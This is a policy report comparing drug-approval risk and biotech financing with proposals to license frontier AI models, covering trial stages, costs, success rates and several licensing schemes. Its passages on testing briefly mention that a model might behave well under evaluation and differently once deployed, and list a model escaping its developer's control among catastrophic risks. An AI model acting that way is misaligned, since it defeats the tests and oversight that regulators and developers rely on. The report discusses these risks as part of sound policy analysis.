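# How drug-approval risk shapes biotech capital and what that suggests for AI licensing

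## The basics of drug approval and biotech finance

An approval requirement bars a firm from selling a product until a regulator has judged evidence about it. New drugs are the best-known case. In the United States, a firm must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and Europe and Japan have similar systems. Some proposals would apply the same kind of rule to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer would then need a licence, meaning government permission, to deploy such a model.

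Judging a proposal to license AI requires working out how a licence would affect AI firms, their investors and the evidence the firms produce about their models. Drugs are a useful comparison, partly because the approval requirement is old and partly because it generates detailed records. Lo and Thakor (2021) note in *Financing Biomedical Innovation* that researchers can use clinical trial data to follow individual drug projects at both private and listed firms, whereas people who study innovation in other industries mostly count patents.

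Much of this evidence concerns approval risk, the chance that the regulator refuses approval, delays it or attaches conditions. Approval risk includes scientific risk, the chance that the drug fails its tests, and regulator risk, the chance that the regulator changes its rules, staff or judgement after the firm has spent its money.

### From the laboratory to the last trial

Suppose a firm has a compound that might prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure. Few compounds get this far. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case, describes a process that starts with tens of thousands of potential drugs and narrows them down over three to six years of laboratory and animal work. Before testing the compound in people, the sponsor (the firm that pays for a trial and applies for approval) must send the FDA its animal results, its manufacturing details and its plan for the first trial. The agency then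 has 30 days to object. It rarely imposes a "clinical hold", but it can do so if, for instance, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk.

Human trials then run in three phases, and FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, gives the usual sizes. Phase I tests how much of the drug the body tolerates and what side effects appear as the dose rises. It takes 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Phase II gives the drug to up to several hundred people with the disease, over several months to two years. These trials are too small to settle whether the drug helps, but they add safety data and help the sponsor design the next trial. Phase III enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and is meant to show a benefit. A drug can look good in Phase II and then disappoint partly because, as Lo and Thakor explain, sponsors pick Phase II patients who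 are likely to respond, while Phase III patients are more like the people who would eventually take the drug.

Every trial needs an endpoint, the outcome it will measure. For the blood-pressure compound, the outcome that matters is strokes, but strokes are uncommon, so a trial that counts them has to be large and slow. A sponsor would much rather measure blood pressure itself, which is a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. The FDA has long accepted blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes.

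The sponsor designs, pays for and reports these trials, and the FDA runs none of them. The sponsor can ask the FDA for advice at any point but doesn't have to follow it.

Drug development costs are contested because most studies have relied on totals self-reported by drug companies. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, instead built their estimates from negotiated trial contracts between 2000 and 2018. The table combines their averages with the FDA's trial sizes. Phases overlap, so the time column counts months from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

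| Stage | What it tests | People in a trial | Months to next stage | Average cost (2018 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Toxicity, early signs of effect | None | 31 | $11.8 million |
| Phase I | Tolerable dose, side effects | 20 to 100 | 17 | $7.1 million |
| Phase II | Side effects, first evidence in patients | Up to several hundred | 27 | $21.0 million |
| Phase III | Benefit in a broad group of patients | 300 to 3,000 | 26 | $89.3 million |
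| FDA review | The whole body of evidence | None | 16 (to approval) | $2.6 million |

The stages add up to a little under ten years, about seven of them after the start of Phase I. Other estimates are longer, such as the average of 10.5 years from Phase I reported by BIO (2021), the biotech industry's trade association. Phase III costs more than twice as much as all the earlier stages combined. Studies that sponsors run after approval add roughly $41 million, bringing the total cost to $172.7 million.

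That is the cost of a drug that succeeds. By all the usual estimates, fewer than one in five drugs that enter human trials are approved, and somebody has to pay for the rest. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate an average cost of $515.8 million per approved drug including failures, and $879.3 million after adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere over the same years. The second figure has a wide range, from $417 million to $1.3 billion, and the best-known earlier estimate is almost $2.6 billion.

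The FDA recently changed how much evidence it normally expects before approving a drug. In its public guide, the agency still tells sponsors to bring data from two large, controlled trials. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one such trial plus confirming evidence would normally be enough. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad the head of its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Confirming evidence can mean data from a related disease, animal models or results for similar drugs. The law had allowed this approach since 1997, but it had not been the default. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. An average Phase III trial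 in the contract data has 630 patients at about $53,000 each, so a sponsor saves about $33 million for every trial it can skip.

### Review, approval and rejection

If the trials succeed, the sponsor files an application. FDA's *Step 4* lists its contents: reports on every study from the animal work to Phase III, safety updates, patent information, any data from trials abroad and the proposed label. The agency first takes up to 60 days to check that the file is complete, and can refuse to consider it if it isn't. On the review team, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors travel to trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. When a question is hard, the FDA may call an advisory committee of outside experts, who give their opinion in public. A senior official decides whether to approve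 the drug.

An approved drug carries a label, agreed between the FDA and the sponsor, that describes how best to use it. If the FDA will not approve an application as it stands, it sends the sponsor a rejection letter, officially a "complete response letter", explaining why. The sponsor can then supply more analysis, run another trial, appeal or give up, and a resubmitted drug may be approved months or years later. The FDA has published these letters since September 2025. Before that, they went only to the company.

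The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application, and within six for a "priority" drug that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. Before 1992, decisions typically took 21 to 29 months, according to American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development*. That year, Congress let the FDA charge sponsors fees to fund its reviews.

The FDA's record on deadlines depends on which drugs are counted. *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, meaning drugs never before sold in the United States. The centre met its deadline for 44 of them and approved 39 in the first round of review. Both figures exclude drugs the FDA rejected. The centre also sent 19 rejection letters for 18 novel drugs that year, so about 29% of its decisions on novel drugs were rejections. The American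 Action Forum puts the share over the past decade closer to one in five for the drug and biologics centres combined. The average review in the table took 16 months, longer than the ten-month target, probably because it includes the initial check and applications that needed a second round.

The yearly number of approvals is fairly steady. The drug centre has averaged about 47 a year since 2016, ranging from 22 to 59, and approvals by the biologics centre brought the 2025 total to 58. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 40 by September 11, 2026, a faster pace than the year before. The agency has kept this up despite a staff shortage. Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026) describes a staff still recovering from the departures of 2025, and Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026) reported another temporary chief on December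 1.

The FDA also regulates medical devices, which it sorts into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no prior review. Makers of Class II devices usually need to show only that the product closely matches one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need clinical evidence and full approval. The FDA occasionally moves a whole type of device from one class to another, so researchers can compare how firms' behavior changed after the move with what happened among device types that were not moved. Researchers can seldom make this comparison for drugs because nearly all new drugs face the same rule.

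### Who pays for the trials

Two kinds of company develop drugs. Large drug companies already have products on sale. They are usually profitable, hold cash and can borrow, and they pay for trials out of their earnings. Biotech firms are smaller and far more numerous. Most have no approved drug, and many have nothing in human trials yet. They lose money every year by design, because they spend on research until a drug candidate works. A few biotech firms, such as Amgen and Gilead, have grown into large drug companies.

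Large drug companies rely heavily on small ones. Lo and Thakor found that only four of the world's 30 best-selling drugs in 2000 came from universities or biotech firms, compared with 24 in 2018. Large companies sold many of these drugs.

A firm with no revenue has to raise outside money, and banks are mostly a poor fit because they want steady income or something they can seize. *Financial Intermediation and the Funding of Biomedical Innovation* (Lo and Thakor, 2022) gives the example of Hybritech, which the drug company Eli Lilly bought in 1986. A bank could have valued and resold Hybritech's diagnostic instruments, but most of the firm's worth lay in research on antibodies against cancer, which it could hardly have borrowed against. So biotech firms sell shares, and they do so in stages.

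The first investors in a biotech firm are usually venture capital funds, which pool money from large investors, buy stakes in young private companies and gain a say in how they are run. Later, the firm sells new shares to the public, known as a share issue, first when it lists on a stock exchange and then again whenever it needs cash. Biotech firms can list early, sometimes with only animal data.

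A firm can also make a rights deal, in which it sells a larger company the right to develop or market a drug. The larger company commonly pays some money upfront, more if the drug passes agreed milestones, and a share of eventual sales. In an acquisition, the larger company buys the whole firm.

Biotech firms time their fundraising around trial results. On the averages above, taking a compound to the end of Phase II costs about $40 million, and Phase III costs another $89 million. If Phase II goes badly, investors can decline to put up the $89 million and lose only what they have already spent. If it goes well, the firm is worth more and can raise the next sum by selling a smaller share of itself. Founders and early investors therefore prefer to raise just enough to reach the next result. A rights deal or a sale of the firm looks most attractive at Phase III, because that phase costs the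 most and a big company can pay for it from revenue.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the firm must raise more money when its trials require it, whatever the state of the market. In a slump, a promising drug candidate can stall for lack of funding. Lo and Thakor find that biotech shares are more sensitive to stock market swings than shares of large drug companies, and investors want a higher return for holding them. The IQVIA Institute (2026), the research arm of a health-data company, found that biotech funding in 2025 was lower than in 2024 but still well above its pre-pandemic level, and that deals between drug companies increased.

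### What approval is worth

Investors accept all this because approval lets the sponsor sell the drug, which earns nothing before then, and protects the drug from copies for a time. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, but firms file early, so trials and review use up much of the term. Approval brings a separate protection called marketing exclusivity, typically three to seven years in which the FDA will not approve a copy of the drug. Exclusivity runs alongside the patent and does not extend it, but Lo and Thakor consider it stronger because a maker of copies can challenge a patent in court but not exclusivity. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years, and half of the novel drugs that the FDA approved in 2025 had rare-disease status. For new biological drugs, which come from living organisms, a 2010 law bars the FDA from approving a close copy for 12 years. Exclusivity does not stop a competitor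 from winning approval for a different drug against the same disease.

Approval also earns the trust of people who cannot check the evidence themselves. Family doctors and most insurers cannot run a trial with 3,000 patients, so they rely on the FDA's judgement. Medicare's drug benefit, for example, generally covers only drugs the agency has approved.

Drug approval comes with a period of exclusivity, when copies are kept off the market, but the two policies come from different laws. In 1962 Congress required proof that drugs work, and in 1983 and 1984 it created the first exclusivity periods. For the two decades in between, American drug firms faced the full approval requirement with only their patents to protect them afterwards.

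## What an AI licence would require

The FDA approves each drug for the uses on its label, before the first sale and on evidence from the sponsor's own trials, and it can later take the drug off the market. People who call for an AI licence have a wider range of schemes in mind. Anyone drafting one has to decide what the licence covers (a model, each version of it, a use or a whole firm), when the developer needs it, what evidence counts, who judges that evidence, and how the government can withdraw permission. Those decisions determine how closely, if at all, the effects of an AI licence would resemble those of drug approval.

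### The main proposals

Drug-style approval for AI entered the American debate in 2023. That year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale deployment (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). A few months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a fuller plan in *Frontier AI Regulation*, with safety standards, a duty to register powerful models and report on them, and some means of enforcement, which might include licences.

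*Certified Safe* (2024) set out a complete procedure that borrows from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation first applies for permission to train it. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. The developer runs them once training ends. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card with the conditions under which the developer may deploy it. A year later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that, according to Reason (2025), would have the Energy Department test and approve advanced models before deployment.

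In 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies added their own proposals. In June Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside the essay. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

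Draft laws followed. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate text that would also give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. In October, Politico described a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) sets out its terms. On December 4, a campaign group published the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent testing before a developer uses or deploys an AI system and would ban the most dangerous systems.

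| Proposal | What it covers | When the check comes | Who judges | Can a developer release first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Models above a computation threshold | Before, during and after training | A regulator | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Advanced models | Before deployment | The Energy Department | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | Large developers of high-computation models | About every six months, with a report at major releases | Outside evaluators, then an agency | Yes |
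| Hassabis | Models above set benchmark scores | Up to 30 days before release | An industry-funded standards body | Yes at first, later no |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | Developers of advanced models | Periodically | Outside evaluators, then a federal judge | Yes |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | AI systems with dangerous abilities | Before use or deployment | Independent testers | Not before testing |

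The last column matters most for a comparison with drugs. A drug company that has heard nothing from the FDA cannot sell, so every month of delay costs it money. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a developer that has heard nothing can go ahead, and the government has to persuade a judge to stop it. The developer risks a sudden block but does not have to wait for permission, so strictly speaking this is not an approval requirement. Evidence on how waiting for approval affects drug firms therefore applies mainly to the proposals with a "no" in that column.

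Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a stricter rule than the one in his company's framework. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's certificate before a new type goes into service. Under Anthropic's (2026) framework, the developer tests its own model, publishes the results when it releases the model, and has an outside evaluator review its six-monthly risk report. An agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or short of time, or if the models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but all of this could happen after customers already have the model.

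### What the licence covers, and when

A regulator needs a way to decide which models require a licence. *Certified Safe* and Anthropic both use the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Anthropic's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. It applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The example model, an invented case, costs $2 billion to build and earns $500 million a month for ten months before newer models replace it. Its developer would easily exceed the revenue threshold, and would also exceed the spending threshold if it built the model within a year.

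Developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed computation threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. Anthropic accepts this and suggests adding a capability threshold later. Hassabis would start with one, counting a model as frontier if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the standards body kept up to date. Scores track ability more closely than computation does, but a model must be trained before it can be tested, so the developer of the example model might have to commit its $2 billion without knowing whether it would need a licence.

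The licence also has to define what counts as a new version. After release, developers adjust their models, customers fine-tune them (train them further on their own data), and other firms connect them to tools and software. Carpenter and Ezell point out that any of these changes can alter the risk, which makes it hard to say when a modified model becomes a new product. Anthropic would require a fresh public report when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or when the developer deploys it with materially weaker safeguards. A licensing law would need a similar test, and its wording would determine whether the example model needed one approval or several in its ten months.

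Licensing a use would come closer to a drug label. The card in *Certified Safe* partly does this by listing permitted conditions of deployment. But the company that builds a model is often not the one that deploys it, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the deployer could do the testing, because it usually has less expertise and cannot see inside the model.

AI licensing raises a timing problem that drug regulators rarely face. A drug that never reaches the market does little harm, but an unlicensed model can do harm if someone steals it, and its developer can use it inside the company. Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies, so a developer has a strong reason to use a new model internally before releasing it.

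A check just before release comes too late for both problems, so the approval process in *Certified Safe* starts before training. Developers would have to describe the model, give a timetable, forecast how its abilities will grow and show their security measures. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also cover use before deployment, while Hassabis's review would come only before release. Anthropic's framework falls between the two. Developers would have to discuss internal models in their risk reports if those models were substantially riskier than the public ones, but most of the penalties concern deployment. Policing internal use would be difficult under any of these plans, and *Certified Safe* puts it first among the obstacles to approval.

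### Who judges, and on what evidence

Anthropic's framework makes the developer the main tester, as a drug's sponsor is, and adds an outside evaluator with access to the company's most capable models and the full text of its risk report. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. Hassabis would have the standards body run the tests itself. At first it would write them with the developers, but later it would build its own and keep them secret, because a developer can train a model to do well on questions the developer has seen. He suggests refreshing the tests about every three months.

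The evaluators would need money, and most of it would come from the industry. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and two colleagues discuss the danger of this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). They compare the arrangement with that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but want only money from outside the industry to pay for defining "safe" and "tested".

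Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FDA also depends on fees from sponsors, but a sponsor can't take its application to another agency, while an AI company might look for a lenient evaluator. The June framework includes some remedies for this "evaluator shopping". An agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and a common fund could pay them. Politico's account of the October draft mentions only the rule on payment.

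The choice of agency is also open. Fortune (2026) noted in July that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would also oversee the new standards body, because no other federal agency has explicit legal power to supervise self-regulatory organisations of this kind. Financial regulators would then be responsible for judgements about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for foreign spies, and that some of its findings would be national security secrets. The FDA, by contrast, can publish its rejection letters.

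OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's plan, evaluators could not block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, found that the plan covered the federal override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Readers can judge any of these proposals by how fully it specifies those three things, since a licence without agreed tests gives the regulator either wide discretion or very little to do.

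### Blocking and withdrawing a model

After approving a drug, the FDA can change its label or remove it from sale. The AI proposals include more measures. Anthropic's framework includes fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. In July, Rep. Lieu's office described a bipartisan House bill that would let regulators slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the severity of the threat.

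These powers work as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and run a copy. No regulator can recall those copies. Hassabis's scheme would apply to both open and closed models, and for an open model the decision before release would in practice be final.

The June framework offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the much more specific October draft, the government could ask a judge to block a model only if a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, and would cost over $1 billion or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft omits automated AI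 research, a fourth risk in the June framework. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, and no other department could suspend a model under the bill.

Critics quoted by Tech Times UK objected that the bill would let technology firms set an acceptable number of deaths. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary decisions, a real concern for anyone investing billions in a model. It would also require the government to show that a disaster was imminent, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe.

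### What is in force

No American law requires a licence to release a frontier model. The main federal text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2. It directed officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret tests of their hacking ability. Under one clause, the section on this scheme cannot be read as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

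The details of the voluntary scheme are not public. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Developers that don't attend White House meetings have trouble preparing for a test whose details they cannot see. The government has also acted against particular models in 2026 without a licensing law, as in the episode covered by Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

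On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Under this arrangement, a company could still release a model in which an auditor had found serious faults.

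California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. These rules go further than the federal government's, but none of these states requires approval before release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to check that high-risk AI products conform to set standards before they go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish this from approval because it does not link required testing to a regulator's veto.

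### How well drug-style approval fits AI

That link is the core of Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell take no position on whether drug approval is a good policy. They find that its workability depends on conditions the drug industry happens to meet. The regulator can identify the product and the firm, and can see when a product is being developed and when a trial is under way. The tests measure known dangers, and doctors, hospitals and insurers help keep unapproved products out of use.

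Carpenter and Ezell see the largest gap in testing. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know what it looks like, how often to expect it in a large trial and how it harms the patient. Nobody has comparable statistics for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Testers usually rely on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and they tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn during training to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

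They also doubt that a regulator could enforce its rules. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI companies face nothing like that scrutiny. Even drug regulators struggle after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised the FDA. A developer could also move training to a country with looser rules, while the model's risks would cross borders easily.

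These 2024 arguments have held up unevenly. The problem with tests remains. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that there was still no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a one-time certificate does not work for a system that changes. The problem of identifying the firms looks smaller. Carpenter and Ezell thought that high training costs might leave a few large developers, which a regulator could watch, and that the huge computing centres they need would be hard to hide. Six companies signed the Accord, but that count excludes foreign developers and anyone who modifies a published model, so the problem is smaller only for the most expensive American models.

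Carpenter and Ezell think approval could become workable if governments build up to it. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to act against products already on sale, and Congress added review before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Each step relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators could similarly learn from reporting rules and incident records while researchers improve the tests. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach is of little use if the worst accident comes early.

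A drug company behaves well in front of the FDA because its future profits depend on the next approval, and new drugs earn more than old ones. This incentive might suit AI licensing even better, because a developer whose models last ten months would return to the regulator far more often and have more to lose from a bad reputation.

### The case against any licence

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in August, he argued that models would pile up waiting for tests and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Plenty of industries do thrive despite safety regulation, as Fortune replied, but they may still have lost useful products to delay.

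Queues are a bigger concern for AI than for drugs. If a review took the ten months the FDA allows for a standard drug, the example model would be obsolete by the end. A 30-day review would take up a tenth of the model's commercial life, which a developer might accept if it could be sure the review would take no longer.

The argument about China depends on how the law is written. Hassabis would apply the tests to any frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever it was developed, so a Chinese company would face the same wait to reach American customers but would have an advantage everywhere else. Carpenter and Ezell give a reason to doubt that countries with looser rules always win. European drug regulation was once weaker than American regulation, but Europe moved toward American standards. However, an unapproved drug cannot cross borders as easily as a model can be downloaded, so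 AI developers may feel less pressure to meet the strictest rules.

Other critics say that existing tools, such as lawsuits, a legal duty of care and the companies' own rules, are enough. Carpenter and Ezell respond that medicine has all of these alongside approval, so having them does not settle whether AI needs approval too. A court can also do little for the victims of a disaster if the damages exceed what the company can pay.

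Amodei agrees with the critics that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and he says this is why Anthropic supported only disclosure rules until June 2026. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. In the same essay he asks for faster drug approval, because he expects AI to produce so many new drugs that the present system, which takes seven or eight years per drug, could not keep up. His explanation for the difference is that AI creates new dangers quickly, while drug regulators assume more danger than future drugs will have. Even if he is right, this leaves open how a new AI regulator would avoid the faults he finds in the FDA.

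### Drugs and AI models compared

How far the drug evidence applies to AI depends on a few differences between the products. Drug companies plan around years of protected sales, and their whole financing system depends on that protection. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis proposes a period of exclusivity for a licensed model. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which developers call distillation. Anthropic's framework would have companies report such copying to the government and to one another, but would not give them patent-like protection.

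| | New drug | Frontier model | Consequence for a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of commercial life | Years, often under patent or exclusivity | Ten months for the example model | The same delay costs a much larger share of earnings |
| Use inside the firm before approval | Little value outside trials | The developer can use it for coding and research | Delay costs less than lost sales suggest, and a check at release misses internal risks |
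| Change after approval | The compound stays the same | Developers and customers keep modifying it | The law must define a new version |
| Reaction to being tested | None | It may behave better under test than in use | A good result is weaker evidence |
| Harm beyond the user | Falls mostly on the patient | A cyberattack or weapon can hurt people who never used the model | Careful users cannot protect everyone else |
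| Protection from copying | Patents, plus exclusivity of three to 12 years | Weak, because of distillation and theft | The developer has less assurance of recovering its costs |

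## Putting a price on approval risk

Before paying for a drug trial, an investor has to weigh a certain cost and a long wait against a small chance of a large income. Lo and Thakor give the usual rule for doing this:

*Expected value = present value of earnings × probability of success − present value of costs*

The present value of a future sum is what it is worth today to someone who could invest the money elsewhere. The cost of capital is the yearly return investors require to fund a project. At 10%, $100 due in one year is worth about $91 today, and $100 due in ten years about $39. The probability of success is the share of drug candidates entering human trials that eventually win approval.

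A licensing requirement can change every part of this calculation for an AI model. The risk of refusal lowers the probability of success, because a refused model earns nothing from customers. Delay lowers the present value of earnings, and testing adds to the costs.

### A worked example

*New Funding Models for Biomedical Innovation* (Lo, 2021) describes a drug project that costs $200 million and has a 5% chance of approval after ten years. If approved, the drug would earn $2 billion a year for ten years, until its patent ran out. Lo uses a 10% cost of capital.

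Ten years of those earnings are worth $12.3 billion on the day of approval. Approval is ten years away, so they are worth $4.7 billion today. A 5% chance of $4.7 billion is worth $237 million. After subtracting the $200 million cost, the project has an expected value of about $37 million.

At a 5% chance of success, the project is only just worth funding. It breaks even at 4.2%, and at 4% it would lose about $10 million on average. Delay matters as much, since three more years before approval would turn the gain at 5% into a loss of $22 million. A regulator can therefore make a drug not worth developing just by asking for a longer trial.

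### How often drugs succeed

Published estimates of the probability of success differ by far more than the one percentage point that makes Lo's project a bad investment. The largest study, Wong, Siah and Lo's *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2018), used about 406,000 trial records from 2000 to 2015 and found that 13.8% of the drug programmes that entered Phase I ended in approval. The rate was 33.4% for vaccines against infectious disease and 3.4% for cancer drugs. Cancer programmes are so numerous that leaving them out raises the overall rate to 20.9%.

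A "programme" here means one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against four cancers counts four times. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's main disease, the rate rose to 21.6%.

Earlier studies had mostly put the overall figure near 10% by estimating the share of drugs that pass each phase and multiplying the shares together. Wong and colleagues tried the same method on their own data and got 6.9%, which was half their main result because trial databases have gaps.

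Missing trial records can make drug approval look less likely than it is. Suppose ten drugs enter Phase I, five go on to Phase II, two of those go on to Phase III, and the regulator approves both. The true success rate is 20%. If the database has no Phase II record for one of the approved drugs, an analyst who looks at one phase at a time sees four of the ten drugs reach Phase II, one of those four reach Phase III, and both Phase III drugs win approval. Multiplying 40%, 25% and 100% gives an estimated success rate of 10%.

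Wong and colleagues avoid this by following each drug along its whole path. If a drug has records for Phase I and Phase III, they assume it passed Phase II. When a sponsor did skip Phase II, it was usually because the Phase I results were so good, so the assumption does little harm. Their result also hardly changed when they used only records from the US government's public trial registry. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, also object to the phase-by-phase method and instead divide the number of new drugs approved by the number that entered Phase I.

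The path method probably errs a little in the other direction. It restores a missing trial only when the drug went on to a later one, so it misses unrecorded trials in which the drug failed. The 13.8% figure may therefore be slightly too high.

The newer figures come from the phase-by-phase method. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor 2024), a paper from the data company Citeline, reports a 6.7% success rate for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. The comparable figure from Wong and colleagues is 6.9%, so the newer figure does not show that the rate has halved since their study. But earlier editions of the Citeline analysis gave 10.4%, 9.6% and 7.9%, so success seems to have become rarer.

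Part of the decline may be good news for investors. Chancellor finds that more than 75% of programmes passed Phase I in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Companies used to treat Phase I mainly as a safety check. Now they often enrol patients, look for early signs of benefit, and drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. But success in Phase III, the most expensive phase, also fell in the latest three years.

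The decline in success rates may have stopped. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were the same as the year before, although development took longer. Among small companies, 75% of programmes that used AI to find or design a drug passed Phase I, well above the rate for similar programmes that did not. The AI group was small, and its Phase II results were no better than those of its peers.

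In Lo's example, whether a cancer project is profitable depends on which estimate of the success rate is used. The project loses $39 million at Wong and colleagues' rate of 3.4% and gains $23 million at Chancellor's 4.7%. Someone judging an industry's claim that a rule has made its projects unprofitable should first find out how the industry counted its failures.

### Failing a trial and failing a review

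Chancellor's figures separate drugs that failed in trials from drugs that the regulator later rejected. The last column of the table applies the rates in turn to 100 drugs entering Phase I.

| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs that stop here, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 52.7 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 34.1 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 6.0 |
| Review | 91.8% | 0.6 |
| Approved | | 6.7 |

Fewer than one drug in a hundred gets through its trials and then fails to win approval. That figure counts final outcomes, whereas the FDA's 2025 rejection rate of about 29% for novel drugs counts individual decisions. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a summary by Citeline's parent company, describes the 92% as programmes that "eventually reach the market". For a drug that has passed its trials, a rejection letter therefore more often delays approval than prevents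 it.

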